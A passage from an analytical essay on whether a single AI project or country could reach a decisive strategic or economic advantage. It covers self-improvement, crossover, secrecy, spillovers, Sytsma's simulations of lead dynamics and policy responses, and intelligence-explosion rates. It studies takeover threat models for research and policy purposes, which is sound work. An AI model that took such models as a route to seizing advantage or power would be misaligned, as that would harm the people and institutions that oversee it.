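Yudkowsky explained the failure differently. Engelbart's team bought its chips and electricity from other companies, so better software did little to improve its hardware. A project's improvements can build on one another only in the work it does itself. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have taken over even with a chip factory, but expected projects to become more dangerous as they made more of their own inputs.

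Self-replicating factories show how much the last few inputs matter. Suppose a factory can make 90% of its own parts, measured by cost, and those parts become almost free. By Amdahl's law, a second factory then costs about a tenth as much as before. It would cost about half as much if the factory could make 50% of its parts, and about a hundredth as much at 99%. Yudkowsky thought several countries might approach full self-replication together, in which case none would gain a sudden military advantage.

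The race becomes much less stable if the researchers run on the technology they are improving. Yudkowsky imagined emulated human minds that run 10,000 times as fast as people and work on making themselves faster. If one team finds a 50% speedup 50 minutes before its rivals, its researchers experience almost a year in that time and may find several more improvements. An ordinary laboratory that finds a 50% improvement in batteries has to wait for someone to build a factory.

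### What sharing changes

Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is so smooth that no project dominates even if nobody shares. In the second, one project dominates if everyone keeps secrets, but not if they share. In the third, a single discovery can be decisive even among projects that share, or a project can leave a sharing agreement and win alone. He put nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) in the second group and AI in the third.

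Hanson objected that people can create a winner-take-all race just by expecting one, because each side then stops trading and sharing. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with the second kind of technology, but thought AI would be winner-take-all whatever people expected. One reason was that AI projects' designs differed too much for them to easily use one another's improvements. Later events weakened this argument. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and rival companies soon built their own models on it.

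Hanson expected trade and information leaks in particular to keep competitors close together, because a winning firm passes part of its gain to the firms that supply it, and rivals copy the best design once information about it leaks. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced far less unequal results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases, partly because people shared more standards.

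An earlier essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001), argues that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and small human tribes once did too, but modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. People could build self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea more easily than in space, but hardly anyone wants to. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but groups that trade are still far ahead.

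Hanson writes that a small group would need a technology with two unusual properties to take over the world. Progress in the technology would have to depend only on earlier progress in the same technology, and that progress alone would have to be enough for the group to dominate everything else. No technology had met both conditions by 2001. That record is a good reason for doubt, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that can do research, since none of the earlier ones could.

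### When does a project run on its own output?

The disagreement is partly about crossover, which *Superintelligence 6* defines more exactly as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In Grace's example, Google makes internet searches 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The faster searches save them 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Even instant searches would save them only 0.5%.

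If Google's products also drove its employees around, planned their meals and organized their thoughts, a 10% improvement in all those products might make the employees nearly 10% more productive. Google would then have reached crossover. Grace finds this hard to imagine for Google, and even harder for most other projects.

Grace also compares a project that provides all its own inputs with one that initially gets most of its help from the rest of the world. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and grow equally fast at first. The following equations are a reconstruction of that comparison, with x as the project's size and the rest of the world fixed at 1:

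self-reliant project's growth = x²

helped project's growth = x × (1 + x) / 11

The self-reliant project's inputs are its own outputs, x. The helped project also uses the world's outputs, so its inputs are 1 + x. Dividing 1 + x by 11 makes both projects start with the same growth, 0.01 per unit of time.

| | Self-reliant project | Helped project |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the size of the rest of the world | t = 9 | t = 19 |
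| Size becomes infinite | t = 10 | t = 26 |

The self-reliant project explodes much sooner and more abruptly. When it doubles in size from 0.1 to 0.2, its inputs also double. The helped project's inputs rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 over the same growth, because it also draws on the rest of the world, whose size is 1. It doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world.

Outside help appears to slow a project down here only because of the division by 11. If both projects could use each unit of input equally well, the helped one would start out growing 11 times as fast, and its size would become infinite at t = 2.4, in about a quarter of the time the self-reliant project would take. The original comparison is still useful for judging what a given growth rate will lead to, because if two projects are growing equally fast today, the self-reliant one will accelerate more.

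A project deciding whether to isolate itself would need to know how much more it can achieve with its own outputs than with the world's. The same equations show how large that advantage must be for isolation to be as fast as accepting help throughout.

| Project's starting size, relative to the rest of the world | Advantage needed per unit of input |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 145 times |
| 1/100 | 22 times |
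| 1/10 | 4.2 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times |

A small project therefore has a strong reason to stay connected, and it can still withdraw later. If it gets twice as much from each unit of its own output as from each unit of the world's, isolation speeds it up only once it is larger than the rest of the world.

In the discussion of the notes, Grace points out that the rest of the world includes other AI projects, which may also be growing fast, and that AI may speed up much of the remaining economy. A project would then have to be larger to reach crossover. A very large project might also keep trading for most of its inputs, so Grace doubts that we should expect crossover by default.

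### Keeping secrets while trading

A project can also buy some inputs and develop others in secret. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman models an AI system that can either improve its own software or earn money to buy hardware:

intelligence = software^α × hardware^β

Here α and β measure how strongly intelligence depends on software and hardware, respectively. To become more intelligent as quickly as possible, the system should spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software and the rest on earning money to buy hardware. If the exponents are equal, it spends half its effort on each. The best split stays the same when hardware gets cheaper. Each hour of paid work then buys more chips, but the system already has more chips, so each additional one helps less, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

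Hoffman argues that self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is the fastest way to progress. If a system can improve faster by trading, its progress depends on the wider economy. And if software is for sale, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading system.

The model's growth depends on α + β, which acts as the returns exponent. Suppose α and β are both 0.6, and two equally fast projects keep their software secret. The exponent is 1.2, so a head start grows. If they share all their software, they can differ only in hardware. Its exponent is 0.6, so the head start fades. Both projects buy hardware on the open market in either case, so trade doesn't prevent a takeover if the most important input isn't for sale.

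Outside money can even make a project more secretive. A project that borrows enough can buy its hardware with investors' money and put all its own effort into software. It still depends on chip makers, but it no longer has to produce anything it can sell.

But secrecy may be hard to maintain or not worth the trouble. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* gives three reasons why leading projects might stay level with each other. First, the most profitable use of a secret AI system may be to rent it out, and a rich rival can then use it to build its own. Second, leaks can show rivals which ideas work, so they catch up faster than the leader can explore. Third, further research may cost more than it earns. Hiring a specialist to save half a cent per sale makes financial sense for a restaurant chain with thousands of branches, but not for a single restaurant. Similarly, projects may stop at the level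 of AI that is profitable in an economy of a given size, and the laggards then have more reason to invest than the leader.

This last force could disappear if research kept earning more than every other investment and the leading projects grew too large for outside investors to match. With increasing returns, the leader could then pull ahead permanently.

### How large a lead survives copying?

Spillovers change the takeover formula from the chapter on growth because rivals learn more when there is more to learn. Suppose that each year they close a fixed fraction of the gap between themselves and the leader, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes:

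yearly change in log lead = growth advantage − catch-up rate × log lead

The lead stops growing when the two terms are equal, so

final log lead = growth advantage / catch-up rate

An agent with s = 10 in a world that grows at 3% a year has a growth advantage of 0.27. Without spillovers, it eventually owns almost everything. If rivals close the gap at a rate of 0.14 a year, the log lead settles at 0.27/0.14, or 1.93, which makes the leader about seven times as large as everyone else combined. Its share is then 87%, just below the 90% threshold for a takeover.

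| Catch-up rate per year | Leader's final size, relative to rivals | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 0.07 | 47 times | 98% |
| 0.14 | 6.9 times | 87% |
| 0.28 | 2.6 times | 72% |
| 0.56 | 1.6 times | 62% |

Small changes in the catch-up rate can change the lead a lot because they affect its logarithm. Halving the rate from 0.14 to 0.07 turns a sevenfold lead into a 47-fold one. A rate of 0.12 would be just low enough for the leader to reach 90%.

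A leader can be far ahead and still make everyone else much richer than they would have been without it. Once the lead has settled, the rivals grow by 30% a year, as fast as the leader, instead of 3%. In the example with a sevenfold lead, they reach any given size about 6.4 years after the leader does.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

It is unclear whether a seven-fold lead in wealth would let one side dominate the other. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo examined how long a technological lead would have to be for that to happen. "Soft takeoff" means gradual AI progress spread over many projects. The researcher Paul Christiano expected it to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to happen 10 to 100 times as fast. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that one project could take over in such a world at more than 30%, although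 many people assume that none could.

The argument starts with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of about 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead should be decisive when progress is 10 times as fast, and a four-month lead when it is 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are common in technology.

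A project could build such a lead without out-researching the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets can use the most ideas, which helps it discover more and move further ahead of the second-best project. The other projects would know more than the leader if they pooled their discoveries, but they don't.

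The argument also depends on the project keeping its secrets. England tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out over several decades. Kokotajlo expects an AI company to do better because it has only a few years' worth of secrets to protect, and far fewer people know them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and finished its own bomb four years after the United States did.

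Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that the original post confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If research becomes ten times as fast, the rival finds 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

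Whether it gets them depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares two identical projects to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. This happens when every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The first car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

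The spillover equation gives a similar result. If nine-tenths of the leader's 30% annual growth came from public ideas that its rivals could use immediately, its growth advantage would be only 3 percentage points. At a catch-up rate of 0.14, the leader would end up 1.2 times as large as its rivals.

The same equation shows how much the speed of leaks matters. Suppose AI makes both the leader and its rivals grow ten times as fast as in the original example. If rivals also learn the leader's secrets ten times as fast, the leader is still only seven times as large, and its lead in time shrinks from 6.4 years to about eight months. If leaks stay as slow as before, the leader goes from an equal start to a 90% share in less than a year, and its lead in time eventually returns to 6.4 years. A commenter on the review noted that spying and leaking are mostly social activities that may not speed up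 along with research. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive lead more likely than in the past, but was unsure whether it outweighs the automatic shrinkage of the lead in time.

A project might also do enough of the world's research that the shrinkage doesn't matter. Kokotajlo guesses that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. According to the review, Christiano agrees that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could.

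The other projects might join forces and deny the leader their public discoveries. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is harder to pool than trade is, because much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would count as a project with a decisive lead. With the second reply, Kokotajlo partly concedes the objection, because a coalition of most of the world's countries is a very different winner from a single company.

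More recent writers also disagree about what a lead is worth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that AI systems that improve AI would widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a single winner more likely. A rival three months behind is 16% less capable than the leader if ability doubles every year, but has only an eighth of the leader's ability if it doubles every month. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to build AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of thinking could completely dominate the others. If it couldn't, the other countries might still catch up.

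### When rivals react to the leader

In the models so far, rivals catch up at a fixed rate, but competitors may try harder when they fall behind. *A Toy Model of the Rat Race* (2007), by the physicists ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner, describes a race in which the distance competitors move depends on their positions. At each step, one randomly chosen competitor moves ahead. The leader moves a random distance of up to its lead over second place. Anyone else moves a random distance of up to m times their gap to the leader. The catch-up factor m measures how strongly competitors react to being behind.

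In a simplified version with two competitors, each moves exactly half its maximum distance, and the outcome depends on m. If the gap starts at 100 metres, the leader's move widens it to 150. With m = 1, the follower then closes half of that, leaving 75, and after many such rounds the gap shrinks to almost nothing. With m = 0.4, the follower closes only a fifth, leaving 120, so the gap keeps growing.

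With m = 4, the follower jumps 300 metres, overtakes the leader and ends up 150 metres ahead, so the gap is as large as before. The gap still grows by half whenever the leader moves, so the jumps get longer over time. Strong reactions can therefore cause larger swings in a race instead of making it more equal. The full model produces three patterns.

| Typical outcome | Catch-up factor, two competitors | Catch-up factor, six competitors |
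|---|---|---|
| The first leader stays ahead | below 0.60 | below about 0.4 |
| Everyone draws level and progress stops | 0.60 to 3.39 | about 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Long quiet periods, then bursts of progress and changes of leader | above 3.39 | above about 1.6 |

The figures for six competitors come from simulations. With more competitors, both thresholds fall, so a weaker reaction is enough to prevent a runaway leader and to cause bursts of growth.

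Averages can be misleading in this model. In the simplified version with m = 0.8, the average gap grows by 5% per step, yet the gap shrinks towards zero in nearly every race. The average grows because in a few races the leader happens to move many times in a row and builds an enormous lead. A forecast of the average lead could therefore be high even if a typical race ended in a tie.

ben-Avraham and colleagues compare the middle pattern to baseball. Batters finished a season with a hit in more than 40% of their turns 25 times between 1871 and 1941, but never since, perhaps because stronger competition has made exceptional players rarer.

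Progress stops completely in the middle pattern because the model assumes that competitors care only about their relative position, so nobody has a reason to move once they are level. An AI company that is level with its rivals can still earn more by building a better product, so its progress would probably continue. The model is more informative about the gap between competitors. It shows that moderate catching up can keep them together, while stronger reactions can repeatedly put a new competitor far ahead.

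## When do links between sectors turn a temporary lead into a lasting one?

Copying shrinks a lead in one area, but a lead in another can restore it. Suppose a country with slightly better AI uses it in more of its economy, learns from that use how to improve the AI, and spends part of the extra income on chips. A rival that is good at catching up in each area may still fall further behind overall.

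*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, works out when this happens. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which such loops make an early lead grow until the follower can't restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term concerns only income. Sytsma leaves open whether such a lead would bring political or military dominance.

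### Three gaps and the links between them

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap compares the quality of their AI, the deployment gap compares how much work AI does in their economies, and the hardware gap compares their capacity to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead, 0.69 means it has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

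change in technology gap = head start + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = head start + λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − τ × excess deployment

change in hardware gap = head start + λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The head starts last 3 to 24 months and then fade. The usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because a bloc learns nothing from AI it can't run. Excess deployment is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

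| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
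| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ is a constant catch-up rate, as in the spillover equation of the previous chapter. If ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, adjusts quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the usable deployment gap.

### When shrinking gaps grow together

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by themselves. The technology gap still grows if deployment adds more to it than catching up removes:

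β × deployment gap > technology decay × technology gap

The deployment gap grows if

ρ × technology gap > deployment decay × deployment gap

Both can hold at once only if

β × ρ > technology decay × deployment decay

A lead grows, however small it starts, if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two decay rates, and fades otherwise.

In Sytsma's example, both decay rates are 0.2 and both cross-effects are 0.9. The lead grows because the product of the cross-effects, 0.81, is well above the product of the decay rates, 0.04. When the two log gaps are equal, each grows at a rate of 0.9 a year from the other's effect minus 0.2 from catching up. The net rate is 0.7, so each gap doubles about once a year. One strong link isn't enough. If β were 0.9 but ρ only 0.04, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.036, which is below 0.04, and the lead would fade.

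When λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough for the technology gap to grow by itself. The lead then grows no matter how weak the other links are, because nothing in the model would reverse it.

In the equations, a bloc with better technology can lose that lead if it is behind in deployment. In the same example, a bloc that is ahead by 0.1 in technology but behind by 0.2 in deployment loses its technology lead after about seven months, because its rival's deployment lead is larger. Sytsma simulated only leaders that started level or ahead in all three areas, so the results don't cover a contest between a bloc with better models and one that uses its models more widely.

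### Scarce hardware as a brake and a moat

The yearly doubling in Sytsma's example can't last, because the deployment gap soon outgrows the hardware gap. The technology gap then depends on hardware, and the leader can widen the hardware gap only by spending income on it. With the example's values of 0.1 for μ and 0.2 for the hardware decay rate, the log gap eventually doubles every 4.5 years.

The table shows what the equations imply if the leader starts with a gap of 0.1 in each area.

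| Years | Income ratio, plentiful hardware | Income ratio, scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 750 | 1.8 |
| 10 | – | 3.4 |
| 15 | – | 14 |
| 20 | – | 320 |

Scarce hardware delays a hundredfold income gap from four and a half years to more than 18. But once income limits hardware, the poorer bloc also finds it harder to buy its way back into the race. Sytsma describes this as a moat. The lead grows if

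β × μ > technology decay × (hardware decay − μ)

In the example, this requires a μ of at least 0.036. Sytsma scales μ to match the share of output that a bloc would devote to additional AI infrastructure, so the minimum is about 3.6% of output. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output, and if μ were that low, the lead would fade.

This part of the model may understate the danger, though. Two blocs that save the same share of their income eventually own ordinary capital in proportion to it, and Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital reflects this. If hardware followed the same rule, any technology lead would widen the hardware gap, and even a little learning from deployment would make the lead permanent.

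Ordinary capital affects only the timing. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are just large enough to eventually double the leader's relative income. If capital adjusts slowly, relative income is only about 1.6 times as high at first, and half of the remaining capital gap takes 8 to 14 years to build up. When hardware is plentiful, capital doesn't influence technology or deployment, so slow capital can't stop those gaps from growing. When hardware is scarce, lower income also slows chip purchases, but the threshold for a lasting lead is the same as with fast capital, because the gaps stand still at the threshold and even slow capital has time to catch up.

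### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn evenly from the ranges above and recorded how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, the leader has 99% of their combined income, well above the 90% threshold for a takeover. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
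|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years but hardly changes whether the lead eventually fades. Sytsma counts the middle group of runs as decisive economic advantages, but the leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

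Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Scarce hardware and reinvested income drove 80 of the others, and the loop between technology and deployment alone drove the remaining two. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology, the leader took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In an online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the fastest of these runs at about three years and the median for runs without self-reinforcing technology at 14.5 years.

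These percentages depend heavily on the range for λx. Because Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, about 62% of the runs had a positive value and were unstable by assumption. With an upper end of 0.1, only 25% would have been. The upper end of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much automated research could speed up AI progress.

Nearly four-fifths of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx. A little over half of the runs with a negative λx converged. The simulations show that links between sectors can produce extreme dominance without self-improving AI, but rarely do so within 20 years. They can't show how likely self-improving AI is.

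### Acting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested whether two policies could still prevent a hundredfold gap if the follower adopted either one once the leader was five times as rich. The first, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion. The second, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

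| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | medium | 6% | 67% |
| Denial | strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Containment | strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In the scarce-hardware example, containment does little because it mainly weakens the effect of technology on deployment, and that effect no longer matters when the leader lacks the hardware to run more AI. At medium strength, containment lengthens the doubling time only from 4.5 years to 5, while denial lengthens it to almost 13.

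Denial mostly fails against self-reinforcing technology because Sytsma assumed denial has a small effect. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, when λx can be as high as 0.50. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better. However, the simulations assume that the policies work, without showing how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could enforce them or what enforcement would cost.

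Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

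### How far can a lead grow?

In the model, the log gap grows in proportion to its size, so the leader's growth advantage increases as it pulls ahead. The ratio of incomes therefore grows faster than exponentially. If λx is 0.5 and the leader starts with a technology gap of 0.1 and no help from deployment, its technology would be better after 20 years by a factor with more than 950 digits.

Such a number shows only that the equations no longer apply. Sytsma presents them as an approximation and needs them to hold only until the gap is a hundredfold. But the blocs start nearly equal, and a hundredfold gap is already far from that. Lowering the target to fiftyfold raised the share of runs that reached it by only about one percentage point, probably because a lead that large doubles very quickly in the model.

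In a footnote, Sytsma acknowledges that the lead would stay finite if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, as they might if there were more for them to copy. The effect could be large. Take a single gap that grows at the rate from the scarce-hardware example, and let the catch-up rate rise with its size:

change in log gap = 0.154 × log gap − c × (log gap)²

The lead stops growing when the log gap reaches 0.154/c.

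| c | Final ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,200 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 |

The final gap may be smaller than the "very large" one Sytsma expects. If c is above 0.07, the leader never reaches a 90% share, even though it would take almost everything in the original model.

The rate of catching up may also be outside Sytsma's range. Sytsma bases it on studies of how quickly research results lose value, typically about 15% a year, and allows at most 0.30 a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries in which the follower closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, a rate of about 1.3 a year. With that rate, the lead in the scarce-hardware example would fade, because the other side of the threshold would rise to 0.13, above the β × μ of 0.09.

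Gan's rate is also unmeasured. It follows from a scenario in which the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. The follower needs the extra time because it has less to copy as the gap closes and must rely more on its own research. The comparison is rough because Gan measures capability on a different scale, but it shows how much the forecast depends on a rate that nobody has measured for AI.

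### If AI can't replace every worker

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can do everything people can. An appendix relaxes this assumption using the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the chapter on slow inputs. Suppose AI does nine times as much work as people. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, another 1% of AI work adds 0.9% to total effective labour. At σ = 2 it adds only 0.75%, so deployment raises income less and the loops that depend on it weaken.

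Sytsma argues that this weakening disappears as AI does more of the work. That is true only if σ is above 1. At σ = 0.5, another 1% of AI work adds just 0.1%, and the contribution keeps falling as AI work increases, because human work becomes the limiting factor.

But even if extra deployment added nothing to output, the log gap in the scarce-hardware example would still double every seven years. In this model, better technology also makes people more productive, and the leader can spend the extra income on hardware. Complementarity could therefore stop the divergence only if it also limited the gains from better technology.

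### What trade changes

Sytsma's blocs don't trade with each other. According to an appendix, trade could widen or narrow the gap, and a follower that can import AI products might have less reason to develop its own.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund paper, includes these links in a model that compares a rich country with a developing one. In the model, "robots" means all technology that replaces workers, including AI. The rich country uses more robots because its wages are higher, so it gains more when robots improve.

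Investment also moves to the rich country, where it now earns more, and this can temporarily shrink the developing economy. Blocking the outflow would prevent this, but people in the developing country would lose the chance to own profitable robots abroad. In another version, robots replace mainly unskilled workers. The developing country's exports become cheaper, and its income can fall permanently.

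In these models, the countries settle at new income levels instead of moving apart forever. Poorer countries can also adopt robots quickly. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China.

Forethought gives another reason trade may spread technology. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside any one country. If several American companies sell AI to German manufacturers, competition between the sellers may leave much of the profit in Germany, where the new robots will also be. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors.

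### When the better product wins

Companies face a similar loop when they use customer data to improve a service. *When does quality beat data?* (Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel, 2026) models an established platform with more data and a new one with a better basic product. In the model, both platforms are free and data gradually loses value as it ages.

In one of their settings, the outcome depends on whether the value of data to users is above or below 0.7. The equations imply that at 0.6, the newcomer starts with 44% of users, overtakes its rival in the third period and has 97% by the seventh. At 0.8, the newcomer starts with 25% and has none left by the second period. A market can therefore tip strongly towards one company even if that company started behind.

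The newcomer wins at 0.6 because its better product attracts enough users to close the data gap, after which the data loop works in its favour. Hagiu and Wright reached the opposite conclusion about data with an earlier model, in which more valuable data helps newcomers catch up. Halaburda and colleagues attribute the difference to their assumption that users' tastes differ, which allows both platforms to keep some customers. They also find that both platforms survive if they continuously share data with each other.

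### Looking for the loop in real data

A growing income gap doesn't by itself show that such a loop exists. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports that income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. In its model, a fixed delay in adopting technology widens the gap when growth speeds up, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. A ten-year delay leaves the leader 1.34 times as rich when both grow by 3% a year and about 14 times as rich when both grow by 30%. In Sytsma's unstable runs, by contrast, the ratio keeps rising even if the leader's growth rate stays the same.

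Recent competition between the United States and China is a rough test of the link from hardware to technology. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, yet its best model's lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If the United States had also been ten times ahead in deployment, a β of 0.9 would have multiplied its relative technology level by about eight in a year, not counting any catching up by China. This suggests that β was much lower or that China caught up much faster than Sytsma assumes.

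Test scores can hide a lasting gap, however. If one model gets 20% of answers wrong and another gets 40% wrong, their scores differ by 20 points. Once they get 1% and 2% wrong, their scores differ by only one point, though the weaker model still makes twice as many mistakes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the same effect for models trained on growing and fixed budgets. On any measure with an upper limit, those on fixed budgets can close the gap in scores even while they fall further behind in computing power.

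Sytsma makes a related point about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match leading American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. The model narrowed the technology gap, but the gaps in deployment and hardware could still have been growing.

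## What do these models imply about an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Bostrom's book describes the pace of this process with one equation:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

Effort is all the skilled work that goes into improving a system, whether people or the system does it. Difficulty is the amount of work each unit of improvement takes. After crossover, the system does most of the work, so effort rises with its capability. If difficulty stays constant, capability then grows exponentially. If difficulty rises as fast as capability, it cancels out the added effort, and capability grows by the same amount every year. If difficulty falls, capability grows faster than exponentially.

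Grace objects that the equation's decisive quantities are unmeasured. Almost any history would fit the equation, because we can always attribute a slow decade to greater difficulty. To make a forecast, we need to measure how quickly difficulty rises as a system improves.

### When does progress speed up by itself?

Eth and Davidson try to measure this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. With better software, each system needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.

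In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two AI researchers. But the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out.

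If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. The threshold is exactly twice as many papers per doubling. The number of researchers also doubles, so each doubling would then take as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson describe this with a single number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so

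length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

In the growth equation from the second chapter, r is the returns exponent for accumulated research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when Eth and Davidson wrote. They guess that it would double every month or two once AI systems did all the research. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

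| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Even a fizzle can start quickly. At r = 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

### What is r?

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, the median computer algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4. Epoch AI made more careful estimates for five narrower fields.

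| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

These figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson adjust for this, and their best guess for AI software today is 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for their experiments each year.

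That range includes most of the outcomes people disagree about, from a thousandfold gain in 85 years to one in 3.3 months. The answer also depends on the form of the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on investment in computing power, which rules out an explosion from software alone.

### What does faster thinking add?

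Suppose the AI researchers become ten times as fast overnight and r stays the same. They do ten times as much research per month, so each doubling takes a tenth as long. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes 19 days instead of 6.3 months. At r = 0.7, it takes 5.4 months instead of 4.5 years, but each doubling still takes 35% longer than the last. After about eight doublings, which take less than three months in total, a doubling takes as long as it did just before the speedup.

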